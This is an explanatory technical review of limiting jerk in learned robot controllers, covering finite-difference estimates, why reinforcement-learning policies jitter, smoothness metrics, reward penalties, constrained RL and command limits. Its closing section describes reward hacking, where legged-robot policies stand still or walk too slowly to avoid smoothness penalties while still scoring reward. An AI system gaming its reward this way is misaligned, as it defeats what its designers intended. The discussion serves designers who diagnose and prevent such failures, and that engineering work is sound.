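# Limiting jerk and rate of change in robot motion: reward penalties, command filters and hard constraints

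## What is jerk, and why limit it?

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, or the third derivative of position with respect to time. A passenger feels jerk when a driver brakes suddenly and the force on the passenger's body changes faster than the muscles can brace. In a robot, high jerk means the forces on a joint change abruptly, and the gears, bearings and links have to absorb the change.

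Limiting jerk matters more now that engineers often train a robot's controller instead of writing it by hand. This training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into an action, such as a target angle for each joint, many times a second. Even when a policy does well in simulation, its actions often jump back and forth from one step to the next. Designers can penalize abrupt changes in the training reward, filter the policy's commands, or make it impossible for a command to exceed set limits. Some add a smoothness term to the training procedure without changing the reward.

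### From position to jerk

Take one rotating joint with angle q, in radians. Its velocity is the first derivative of q (rad/s), its acceleration the second (rad/s²) and its jerk the third (rad/s³). The robot's sensors usually supply only readings of the angle, one every Δt seconds. Programmers therefore estimate the derivatives by finite differences, subtracting each value from the next and dividing by the interval:

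v[k] = (q[k] − q[k−1]) / Δt

a[k] = (v[k] − v[k−1]) / Δt

j[k] = (a[k] − a[k−1]) / Δt

*TrueÆdapt* (2020), a method for keeping a robot arm within its limits, uses the same relation to find the highest acceleration that the jerk limit allows at the next step. It multiplies the jerk limit by the control interval and adds the product to the current acceleration.

The jerk estimate is (q[k] − 3q[k−1] + 3q[k−2] − q[k−3]) / Δt³, and dividing by Δt³ magnifies every measurement error. At 100 readings a second, Δt³ is one millionth, so an error of 0.0001 rad in a single reading can shift the estimate by 300 rad/s³. Researchers therefore smooth the data first, but the amount of smoothing affects the result. *GROOVE* (2026), which tests a way of reducing jerk on a physical UR5e arm, repeats its calculation with smoothing windows of 9, 11 and 15 samples. The reduction in the tool's translational jerk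 varied only from 16.0% to 16.6%, while the reduction in rotational jerk varied from 17.9% to 21.9%. It is therefore safer to compare two controllers under the same smoothing than to rely on the jerk figure for one controller alone.

Slow sampling has the opposite problem, because it hides fast motion. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) reports jerk of 10.4 to 66.2 rad/s³ for an arm's joints, based on data at about 5 frames a second. Data at that rate cannot represent oscillations above 2.5 Hz, so these values are not comparable with those from a sensor that takes 100 readings a second.

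The hidden frequencies are the ones that matter most. If a joint oscillates as q(t) = A sin(2πft), each differentiation multiplies the amplitude by 2πf, and the peak jerk is A(2πf)³. For an oscillation of 0.01 rad, a little over half a degree:

| Frequency | Peak velocity | Peak acceleration | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.063 rad/s | 0.39 rad/s² | 2.5 rad/s³ |
| 5 Hz | 0.31 rad/s | 9.9 rad/s² | 310 rad/s³ |

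Multiplying the frequency by five multiplies the jerk by 125. *Jerk-limited Traversal of One-dimensional Paths and its Application to Multi-dimensional Path Tracking* (2024) sets limits of 150 to 400 rad/s³ on the seven joints of a KUKA iiwa arm. The 5 Hz tremor would exceed the limits on five of those joints, but its speed stays below a fifth of the arm's lowest velocity limit, so a check on speed alone would miss it.

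### From command to motion

A policy does not move a joint directly. It issues an action, and the robot's software holds that action constant until the next one arrives. Between the two, a faster low-level controller works out what the motors should do. On a robot neck moved by tendons, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, ran the policy 30 times a second above a controller that ran 3,000 times a second. A common low-level controller for joint angles sets

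torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × velocity

where Kp is the stiffness and Kd the damping. The motor then produces that torque as far as it can, and the link moves according to its inertia, friction, gravity and whatever it touches.

Heavy links cannot keep up with rapid reversals, so a command can be rougher than the motion that follows. Raffin and colleagues describe a physical robot as a low-pass filter, which weakens fast changes more than slow ones, so successive disturbances may cancel. The motor still has to produce the reversing torque, even when the links do not follow it.

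The motion can also be rougher than the command. Each new target is a small step, and the torque jumps by Kp times the step size, so a stiff controller turns modest steps into sharp accelerations. A foot undergoes high jerk when it strikes the ground, even when the command is gentle. *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of controller gains, found less oscillation on physical robots when the policy issued commands less often, which gave the joints time to settle. It also hypothesizes that stiff, heavily damped controllers amplify small errors in the simulation because they respond to every deviation with high torque.

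Careful studies measure the smoothness of the commands and of the motion separately. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) applies one jitter formula to the actions, joint velocities and torques. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compares a humanoid policy trained with smoothness rewards against one trained under explicit limits. In simulation, the second policy's commands to the upper body changed 62% less from step to step, but the acceleration of those joints was only 48% lower.

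### Why learned policies jitter

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy picks an action, and a formula written by the designer computes a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor slightly below 1. Most algorithms for continuous control add random exploration noise to the policy's output to try actions the policy would not otherwise choose.

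In reinforcement learning, the return depends on smoothness only if the designer makes it. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows the result on a toy problem. The agent observes the gap between its position and a goal, and its action is added to its position, so the ideal action equals the gap. The trained agents instead learned something close to a two-valued rule, pushing hard one way or the other, and oscillated around the goal.

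Optimal control theory gives a reason to expect this. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, consider a reward that depends only on the robot's state, for a system in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The quantity to maximise at each instant is then a linear function of the action, so over a bounded range it reaches its maximum at one end, unless its slope is zero. The best action is therefore full force in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. Adding a penalty on the square of the action generally removes this behaviour. The researchers also trained policies that could choose only the two extremes, and on most of their simulated tasks these did about as well as ordinary policies. The ordinary policies could choose anything in between, but mostly ended up at the extremes too.

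This explains large actions better than frequent switching, since a policy can push at full force for a long time without switching. The switching rate depends partly on the simulator. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), on balancing a pole on a cart, points out that a short simulation step improves numerical accuracy but also lets the policy switch artificially fast. Simulators also often assume that a motor can follow any change in torque instantly, and a policy can come to rely on changes that no real motor can produce (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*).

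Exploration also adds fast noise, because the standard method draws a new random number at every step. Raffin and colleagues measured the roughness of actions on a scale from 0, for a constant action, to 100, for an action that jumps between its limits at every step. A simulated four-legged robot scored 2.0 without exploration noise and 5.1 with it. The noise also raised the return from 2,600 to 3,394. Engineers can switch the noise off after training, so it explains rough motion during training on a physical robot better than it explains jitter in a finished policy.

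Finished policies jitter largely because a network's output can change a great deal when its input changes a little. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the rate of change of the action u into two parts:

du/dt = J · ds/dt + J · dε/dt

Here s is the true state of the robot, ε is the sensor noise, and J is the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each input. The first part comes from the robot's own movement and the second from noise alone, and steep slopes enlarge both. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) likewise attributes fluctuating actions to a high Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how steep the function gets.

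Ahn and colleagues tested the sensitivity on a simulated one-legged hopper trained with the widely used PPO algorithm. They disturbed each input by up to half of its normal spread, with the exploration noise switched off. The smoothness score (lower is smoother) rose from 1.16 to 1.94, and the return fell by half. On a physical robot the effect can reinforce itself, because a jittery action shakes the robot, which changes the next observation. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes slight sensor noise growing this way into oscillation and loss of control. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) names two other triggers: states that the policy never met in training, and differences between the simulated and real dynamics.

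*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces abrupt changes in a policy's actions to the critic, the second network in actor-critic algorithms. The critic estimates the return that each action will bring, and the policy learns to choose actions with higher estimates. If the action the critic rates highest changes abruptly between neighbouring states, a policy that follows the critic closely will change its action abruptly too.

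### What jerky commands do to a robot

The most direct evidence of damage comes from the tendon-driven neck. Raffin and colleagues began training on it with ordinary exploration noise but had to stop early because the rapid changes in the commands were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* describes a command filter as critical for protecting its cart-and-pole equipment. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) kept one unsmoothed handstand policy off their four-legged robot for fear of breaking it, so they did not measure whether it would cause damage.

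The evidence on slow wear and resonance is thinner, although the mechanism of resonance is well understood. Links and gears flex like stiff springs, and each structure has natural frequencies at which it vibrates most readily. A sudden change in force contains a wide band of frequencies, so it is likely to excite some of them and leave the arm vibrating after the motion should have ended. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) states that unbounded jerk shortens the life of joints and excites natural frequencies, but it takes these claims from earlier work and measures neither effect. *On the Performance of Jerk-Constrained Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Industrial Manipulators* (2024) lists less vibration and longer gear life among the well-known advantages of a jerk limit. Neither statement lets a designer calculate how much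 longer a joint would last if jerk were reduced by a given amount.

Smoother control may also save energy. In tests by Mysore and colleagues, a quadrotor drone drew an average of 22.87 amperes under an earlier neural controller and 4.86 under their own smoother policies. The two also differed in their training rewards, so smoothness may not account for the whole saving, and the smoother policies followed the pilot's commands less closely (an average error of 9.28 degrees per second against 5.19). Smoother control did not always draw less current, since a conventional controller had a better smoothness score than one of the learned variants but drew slightly more current (8.07 amperes against 7.59). *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* also reports that a four-legged robot used energy more efficiently when it walked more smoothly.

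On the UR5e arm, *GROOVE* cut the tool's translational jerk by 16% and the rate at which the joint currents changed by 29%. The second figure indicates strain on the drives, not energy use. Low jerk does not imply low motor current, although *A Framework for the Systematic Evaluation of Obstacle Avoidance and Object-Aware Controllers* (2025) treats the two as synonymous. An arm holding a heavy load motionless has no jerk but can draw a large current.

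Jitter can also ruin sim-to-real transfer, the step from a simulated robot to a physical one. Ahn and colleagues trained policies to bring the end of an arm to a target and keep it there for one second, then ran them on a Franka arm with 36 targets. The plain PPO policy stayed within 5 cm in 88.5% of simulated trials but only 2.8% of real ones. On the real arm it oscillated more than in simulation and could not stay near the target. Two smoother policies, both close to perfect in simulation, stayed within 5 cm in 0% and 16.7% of real trials. With the tolerance at 10 cm, they succeeded in 50.0% and 72.2%, against 8.3% for plain PPO. Smoothness evidently helped the arm stay near the target, but something else kept it from staying within 5 cm in most trials. Varying the simulated physics during training is a common way to prepare a policy for a real robot. The researchers had not done this,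 which may be part of the reason.

### How researchers measure smoothness

| Measure | Calculation | Usual object |
|---|---|---|
| Mean jerk | Average of the absolute jerk | Motion |
| Peak jerk | Largest absolute jerk | Motion |
| Standard deviation of jerk | Spread of the jerk around its average | Motion |
| Mean action difference | Average change between successive actions, sometimes squared | Command |
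| Smoothness score | 2/(n·fs) · Σ M_i·f_i | Command |

Peak jerk shows a single jolt that an average over a long motion would hide. When a joint starts and ends at rest, its positive and negative jerks cancel and their signed average is about zero, so the standard deviation of jerk is nearly the same as the root-mean-square jerk that some studies report.

Mysore and colleagues introduced the smoothness score. A Fourier transform splits a sequence of actions, taken at fs actions per second, into n components with frequencies f_i and amplitudes M_i. The score is the average over these components of each frequency, divided by fs/2 (the highest frequency the sequence can contain) and multiplied by its amplitude. Lower scores mean smoother actions. Mysore and colleagues warn against comparing scores between tasks, because the amplitudes depend on what the actions are and how large they need to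 be.

Comparing scores across control rates also needs care, because the same physical tremor scores lower at a faster rate. Christmann and colleagues describe the score as independent of the control frequency, and dividing by fs does put all rates on one scale, but a 5 Hz oscillation is a smaller fraction of fs at 100 actions a second than at 50.

The measures also differ in how heavily they weight fast oscillation. When the 0.01 rad oscillation goes from 1 Hz to 5 Hz at a fixed sampling rate, its contribution to the smoothness score increases by a factor of 5, the mean squared action difference by about 25, and the jerk by 125. A policy can therefore improve substantially on the first two measures and still have a small, fast tremor that dominates its jerk.

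Jerk has the same units whether it is calculated from commanded or measured motion. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* reports jerk in rad/s³, calculated from the joint angles commanded by the software. Only sensor readings from the moving joints can show how much of that jerk occurred in the arm's actual motion.

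## How does a reward penalty smooth motion?

Reinforcement learning can add jerk when the reward ignores smoothness. *SmoothVLA* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. One version learned from demonstrations. The other went through reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which is zero except at a few moments, such as when the robot completes its task. The tool's average jerk was 0.374 m/s³ after learning from demonstrations and 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning, about 7% higher, and it rose in all four groups of tasks.

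A reward penalty puts a price on abrupt changes. At each step t, the training program subtracts a charge from the task reward r:

r′[t] = r[t] − w · p[t]

Here p measures how abruptly the action or motion changed, and w is a weight the designer chooses. A sudden change increases the total reward only if it adds more task reward than the penalty subtracts.

Most designers square the change in action, so one large jump is penalized more than several small ones that add up to the same change. If an action has to go from 0 to 0.4, a single jump incurs a penalty of 0.16w, while four steps of 0.1 incur 0.04w in total. The policy therefore tends to spread a movement over several steps. This delays the movement and may reduce the task reward, so the amount of spreading depends on the penalty weight w.

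### The usual penalties

| Penalty | Charge p[t] |
|---|---|
| First difference (action rate) | ‖a[t] − a[t−1]‖² |
| Second difference | ‖a[t] − 2a[t−1] + a[t−2]‖² |
| Third difference | ‖a[t] − 3a[t−1] + 3a[t−2] − a[t−3]‖² |
| Joint acceleration | Sum over joints of (acceleration[t])² |
| Joint jerk | Sum over joints of ((acceleration[t] − acceleration[t−1]) / Δt)² |

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squares of all components, usually one per joint. When the action is a target angle, the three differences correspond to the commanded velocity, acceleration and jerk, apart from powers of the time step Δt. When the action is a torque, the first difference is closest to jerk, because torque produces acceleration and so a jump in torque causes a jump in acceleration.

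The acceleration and jerk penalties apply to the robot's motion, not the command. A simulator provides motion data without sensor noise, which is the main difficulty in calculating jerk on a physical robot. The penalties also lower the policy's reward when there are shocks that its commands did not directly cause, such as a foot hitting the ground.

Designers often combine a penalty on the command with one on the motion. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, uses the action-rate and joint-acceleration penalties together. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) also uses both, with a weight of 0.00000025 on the acceleration penalty and 0.1 on the action-rate penalty. The smaller weight does not mean the acceleration penalty is weak. The 400,000-fold difference mostly reflects units, because squared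 accelerations in rad/s² are very large numbers. The paper's four-legged robot takes 50 actions a second, and an action of 1 shifts a joint's target by 0.5 rad. If the joint followed its target exactly, the two penalties would be equal for an oscillation of about 4 Hz.

In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) penalize each leg joint's squared velocity plus 0.01 times its squared acceleration to avoid vibration. When a joint oscillates faster than about 1.6 Hz, the acceleration term is the larger of the two. The reward also penalizes the first and second differences of the target angles, with equal weights.

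### Why the policy must see its past actions

Suppose that, without the action-rate penalty, the best action for the current sensor readings would be about 0.5. If the previous action was 0.4, the penalty for choosing 0.5 is 0.01w. If it was −0.4, the penalty is 0.81w, and a smaller move may be better. A policy that receives only the sensor readings cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to respond to both in the same way. A critic with the same inputs can only learn an average of the two penalties.

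Standard algorithms assume that the current state and action are enough to determine the expected reward and what happens next. This is called the Markov property, and a penalty on past actions breaks it unless those actions are part of the state. A penalty of order k needs the last k actions. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore extend the state to

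s̃[t] = [s[t], a[t−1], a[t−2], a[t−3]]

For a robot with 12 joints, the third-order penalty adds 36 numbers to the policy's input. Hu and colleagues use a first-order penalty and supply only the last action. A recurrent network can also keep track of older actions itself, because it carries information from one step to the next.

### What the order of the penalty changes

The order determines which frequencies the penalty makes expensive. Take an action that oscillates with amplitude A and frequency f, on a robot that takes fs actions a second:

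a[t] = A sin(2πft/fs)

Subtracting the previous action gives

a[t] − a[t−1] = 2 sin(πf/fs) · A cos(2πf(t − ½)/fs)

If an action sampled at rate fs oscillates at frequency f with amplitude A, the difference between consecutive actions oscillates at the same frequency with amplitude gA, where g = 2 sin(πf/fs). Each further difference multiplies the amplitude by g again, so the k-th difference has amplitude gᵏA. For a given A, the squared penalty is therefore proportional to g²ᵏ.

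The factor g equals 1 when sin(πf/fs) is one half, which happens at f = fs/6. Above one sixth of the control rate, each further order makes an oscillation more expensive. Below it, each further order makes the oscillation cheaper. At 50 actions a second the crossover is at 8.3 Hz, and the relative charges for oscillations of equal amplitude are:

| Frequency | First order | Second order | Third order |
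|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.016 | 0.00025 | 0.0000039 |
| 5 Hz | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.056 |
| 8.3 Hz | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 Hz | 2.6 | 6.9 | 18 |
| 25 Hz | 4 | 16 | 64 |

At the same weight, the third-order penalty for a slow 1 Hz swing is about 4,000 times smaller than the first-order penalty, but for an action that reverses at every step (25 Hz) it is 16 times larger. A target that moves at constant speed receives a first-order penalty at every step but no second- or third-order penalty.

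A third-order penalty separates tremor from deliberate motion much better than a first-order one, but it needs a larger weight to penalize the tremor as heavily. The 5 Hz tremor that can exceed an industrial arm's jerk limits receives a penalty of 0.056 under the third order, compared with 0.38 under the first. However, the third-order penalty for this tremor is about 14,000 times that for a 1 Hz swing of the same size, while the first-order ratio is only 24.

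Lee and colleagues' leg controller also issues 50 commands a second. They penalise both the first and second differences, and at that rate the second-difference penalty is larger only for oscillations above 8.3 Hz.

### What the control rate changes

Suppose an engineer raises the control rate from 50 to 100 actions a second and the robot makes the same slow movement. Each step now covers half the change, so the first difference falls to a half, the second to a quarter and the third to an eighth. The squared penalties therefore fall by factors of about 4, 16 and 64. If the task reward per step stays the same, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the task reward by the same factor.

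Multiplying the weight by 4, 16 or 64, or dividing each k-th difference by Δtᵏ before squaring it, restores the penalty for slow movement. Either correction also raises the per-step penalty for the fastest jitter by the same factor, because an action that reverses at every step has the same differences at any control rate. A weight from one robot is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another that runs at a different rate.

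The control rate also changes how penalties of different orders compare. For a 10 Hz tremor, the third-order penalty is about twice the first-order penalty at 50 actions a second, but only about a hundredth of it at 200. The joint-acceleration penalty depends less on the control rate because it is in physical units.

### Is the third order best?

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the third-order penalty gives the best balance between smoothness and performance. They used the PPO algorithm to train policies on four standard simulated tasks: a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a spacecraft that has to land. Every penalty had a weight of 0.1, and they repeated each training run with five random seeds. Each cell below gives the mean reward and its standard deviation across seeds, followed by the standard deviation of the third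 difference of the actions, which they call jerk.

| Task | No penalty | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,052 ± 146; 6.81 | 990 ± 222; 2.81 | 937 ± 36; 1.73 | 725 ± 70; 1.44 |
| Hopper | 1,977 ± 629; 8.01 | 1,711 ± 649; 2.57 | 1,577 ± 947; 2.83 | 1,379 ± 845; 1.82 |
| Reacher | −6 ± 2; 0.158 | −4 ± 1; 0.144 | −5 ± 2; 0.143 | −5 ± 2; 0.097 |
| LunarLander | 204 ± 90; 2.52 | 102 ± 125; 2.22 | 185 ± 103; 1.50 | 230 ± 68; 1.05 |

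The third-order penalty gave the lowest jerk on every task, reducing it by 78.8% on HalfCheetah, 77.3% on Hopper, 38.6% on Reacher and 58.3% on LunarLander. These reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, because jerk varied little between seeds. They are also unsurprising, because the comparison measures jerk as the third difference of the actions, which is the same quantity the third-order term penalizes. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Reacher the actions are torques, so this measure is not the jerk of the joints, which the experiment did not measure.

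The effect on reward is much less certain. The only clear change is on HalfCheetah, where reward fell by 31%, from 1,052 to 725, a large drop compared with the spread. Ahmed and colleagues describe the loss as modest. The 30% drop on Hopper could be chance, since the difference is 598 and its standard error, calculated from the five seeds, is about 470. The rise on LunarLander, from 204 to 230, is only half its standard error. The paper does not state whether these rewards include the penalty. If they do, part of the loss on HalfCheetah would come from the penalty rather than from worse running.

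A more basic problem is that equal weights do not make the penalties equally strong. Ahmed and colleagues gave every order the same weight so that scale would not distort the comparison, but the squared differences being penalized vary in scale with their order. If PPO's exploration noise has variance σ² and is independent from step to step, its expected squared difference is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference formula, which gives 2σ² for the first order, 6σ² for the second and 20σ² for the third. On pure noise, the third-order penalty was thus ten times as strong as the first-order one.

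A first-order penalty with a larger weight might have reached the same smoothness with either more reward or less. Testing this would require trying several weights for each order and comparing the rewards of equally smooth policies. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning for each application. They also applied the third-order penalty to a simulated two-zone heating and cooling system and report 60% fewer equipment switches, which suggests a practical benefit beyond lower measured jerk, though not for robots.

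Panchal and colleagues compared two rewards on a humanoid, one with a first-difference penalty and one with both first- and second-difference penalties. With both penalties, the average action rate fell from 4.57 to 1.72 rad/s in the upper body and from 11.99 to 5.92 rad/s in the lower body. The return from following the commanded velocity also fell, from 39.02 to 36.02. The cause of these changes is similarly ambiguous. They adapted the two rewards from different earlier projects, and adding a second penalty of any order increases the total penalty, so the changes may not be due to the second penalty's higher order.

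### Choosing the weight

The policy still jitters if the penalty's weight is too small. With too large a weight, it avoids the penalty by hardly changing its action and never learns the task. The range of weights that works depends on the task. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), policies were trained to imitate movements. A large action-change penalty slowed learning but improved the final imitation on most movements, though it made learning fail on the backflip.

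Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, widen the workable range by charging only for changes above a threshold. Their quadrotor drone picks up objects with a hook, and its policy sets the total thrust and three rotation rates. The penalty is

p[t] = ‖max(|a[t] − a[t−1]| − h, 0)‖

where h is the threshold, 0.12 in their final training. The formula applies to each component of the action separately, and the bars then combine the four results into one length. A change of 0.10 in one component costs nothing, and a change of 0.15 costs 0.03w.

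They tested the idea in simulation on the hooking part of the task, with weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. With the threshold, the policy completed the task at all three weights. Without it, the policy succeeded only at 0.02, where training later became unstable. At the larger weights, the actions changed very little from step to step, but the drone did not learn to hook the object. The task reward in this test is at most 0.6 per step, so at a weight of 2.0, an average change of 0.3 would cancel all of it.

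The test shows that the designer can choose the weight less carefully with the threshold version, since weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave similar task rewards and similar smoothness. The threshold affected smoothness more than the weight did, and lowering it led to smaller changes between actions with little effect on the task reward. The test does not show that the threshold version gives smoother actions for the same task performance, because the threshold also makes the penalty weaker at any given weight.

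The disadvantage is that jitter within the threshold is not penalized. With h = 0.12, an action component can flip between −0.06 and 0.06 at every step without penalty. The threshold's effect also depends on the control rate, because a limit of 0.12 per step allows twice as much change per second when the rate doubles.

Jin and colleagues also introduce the penalty late. For the first 60,000 training steps, the policy learns to hook and carry objects without any penalty for abrupt actions. The smoothness, speed and tilt penalties begin after that. On the physical drone, a policy trained without the thrust penalty still completed its delivery, but its thrust changed more abruptly.

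Other designs flatten the penalty for large jumps. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces the penalty with a positive reward for smoothness. Each joint earns exp(−|a[t] − a[t−1]| / σ), where σ sets the sensitivity, and this reward is averaged separately over the leg joints and the arm joints. Each average has a fixed maximum regardless of the number of joints, so the legs do not outweigh the arm merely because they have more joints. The weakness is that very large jumps lose hardly more reward than large ones. A jump of 5σ already loses more than 99% of the reward, so a jump of 10σ loses almost nothing extra, whereas a squared penalty would be four times as large at 10σ as at 5σ.

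### Letting training adjust the weight

Panchal and colleagues point out that penalty weights have no physical units, so designers have to retune them by trial and error for each new environment. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a limit instead. The designer defines a cost C for each step, such as the squared change in the action, and a limit d on the expected total. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

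maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return and J_C the expected sum of the costs, usually discounted like the rewards. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common way to solve this, called Lagrangian relaxation. It turns the two conditions into a single expression, which training maximises over the policy and minimises over a number λ ≥ 0:

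J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, plays the part of the penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier, for example by

λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C − d))

where β is a learning rate. The weight rises while the policy costs more than the limit and falls when it costs less. Suppose the limit is 60, the current cost is 80 and β is 0.01. The next update then raises λ by 0.2.

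For any fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so the objective reduces to an ordinary reward penalty with weight λ. The method automates the search for a weight but does not remove the conflict between smoothness and the task. It can still help learning, because a multiplier that starts at zero lets the policy learn the task before the penalty grows, much like the late start that Jin and colleagues programmed by hand.

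In *ECO* (2026), a humanoid learns to walk with a limit of 60 J on its mean energy cost, and the multiplier starts at zero. With a smaller β, the multiplier changed more slowly and the robot used more energy early in training. Performance was worse with three constraints than with the original two, and episodes were shorter with four than with three. The designer no longer tunes a penalty weight directly but still has to choose the limits, the learning rates and the number of constraints.

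Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, apply the method to smoothness. They limit the change between successive commands to an aircraft, deriving the limit from how fast the actuators or commands may move. For example, an actuator limited to 2 rad/s that receives 50 commands a second can move 0.04 rad between commands. The smoothness term is in the policy's training loss rather than its reward, but its weight rises and falls in the same way. In simulation, their controller was smoother than a version without the term and a filter, and it followed the target angle of attack more accurately. The simulation assumed noise-free measurements, which make smooth control easier.

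Two further methods from 2025 extend the idea. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), on robot locomotion, adapts the reward weights to meet constraints. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines the whole task through constraints, so training sets the relative weights of all the objectives.

### Why a limit on the average is not a limit at each step

A constraint on the expected total cost does not restrict when the cost occurs. If the average cost over 1,000 steps may not exceed 1, a policy can satisfy the limit with 999 steps of zero cost and one step with a cost of 1,000. That one step could be a jolt that breaks one of the robot's gears. The expectation also averages over episodes, so a policy can meet the limit despite a rare violent episode if most episodes are gentle. Discounting weakens the limit further, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less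 than 1% of the same cost at the start.

*MDPO* (2026), which trains robot hands to handle objects, uses some constraints to limit the cumulative cost and others to limit the cost in each state.

Panchal and colleagues also set smoothness limits for every step, but they enforce them through training, without a multiplier. The program compares each joint's action rate, acceleration, torque and velocity with a limit. Values below 70% of the limit have no effect. Above that, the program treats the episode as ending with some probability. This probability approaches 25% near a lower-body limit and 50% near an upper-body limit, and can rise to 100% beyond the limit. An episode that ends earns no more reward, so the policy learns to stay away from the limits.

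In simulation, the constrained method still let at least one joint exceed its acceleration or action-rate limit on 0.10% to 0.16% of steps, depending on the limit and the part of the body. With the first-difference penalty alone, violations occurred on 5% to 8% of steps. With both first- and second-difference penalties, the rate was 0.15% to 0.31%, close to that of the constrained method, even though training with these penalties did not use the limits.

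Making the probability rise more steeply cut violations to between 0.02% and 0.05%, but increased the average error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s. Starting the warning zone at 50% of the limit instead of 70% made training collapse, and violations in the upper body rose to about 4% of steps. None of these settings brought every violation rate to zero. Training only changes how likely the policy is to issue a bad command, so guaranteeing that every step stays within the limit requires checking or changing commands before they reach the motors.

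## How can a policy exploit the penalty?

Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted. A smoothness penalty can lead to it in two ways. Sometimes the reward measures the right things but weights them badly, so that a smooth failure scores higher than a rough success. The policy has then optimised the reward correctly, and the fault is in the designer's weights. Sometimes the reward measures only a proxy for what the designer cares about, such as the smoothness of the commands instead of the joint motion, and the policy improves the proxy without improving the motion.

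Changing a penalty's weight can fix a penalty that is too weak or too strong, but not one that measures the wrong quantity. In that case, a larger weight may only make the policy optimize the wrong quantity harder. The two failures look alike during training. NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a page of practical advice from a team that trains walking and manipulation policies, recommends plotting task metrics beside the reward. If the reward rises while the metrics stagnate, the policy is hacking the reward.

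### Standing still

Many legged robots learn to walk by tracking a commanded velocity. Take a reward of

r = exp(−e² / 0.25)

where e is the gap between the commanded and actual speed in m/s. Perfect tracking earns 1 per step. With a command of 0.3 m/s, a motionless robot has an error of 0.3 and still earns exp(−0.36), or 0.70. Walking can add at most 0.30, so it stops paying once its penalties exceed 0.30 a step. The margin depends on the command:

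| Commanded speed | Reward for standing still | Most that walking can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The same penalty can therefore eliminate slow walking while leaving fast walking intact. It can also have a milder effect that is easy to miss, where the robot walks a little too slowly. The tracking reward is flat at its peak, so walking slightly below the commanded speed loses almost no reward and reduces any penalty that grows with speed. If walking at speed v incurs a penalty of v² per step, the best response to a command of 0.3 m/s is about 0.24 m/s.

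Christmann and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit the penalty by doing very little, but they do not test this. Jin and colleagues document a case in which a drone never learned to hook its load under the larger penalty weights.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, describe a related stall in a humanoid. On stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle, and the robot never crossed when the exponential tracking reward was used alone. They attribute this to avoiding falls, not to smoothness penalties, but a policy is more likely to stop for either reason if it is rewarded for standing still.

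To fix this, they add a bonus of 1.5 per step whenever the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command. In the same reward, perfect tracking of the commanded velocity earns 2.0, not counting a separate term for turning. If the kernel width were 0.25, as above, the robot would gain 2.10 per step by walking at 0.3 m/s with the bonus, compared with 0.60 without it. The wide band lets the robot slow down to climb without losing the bonus.

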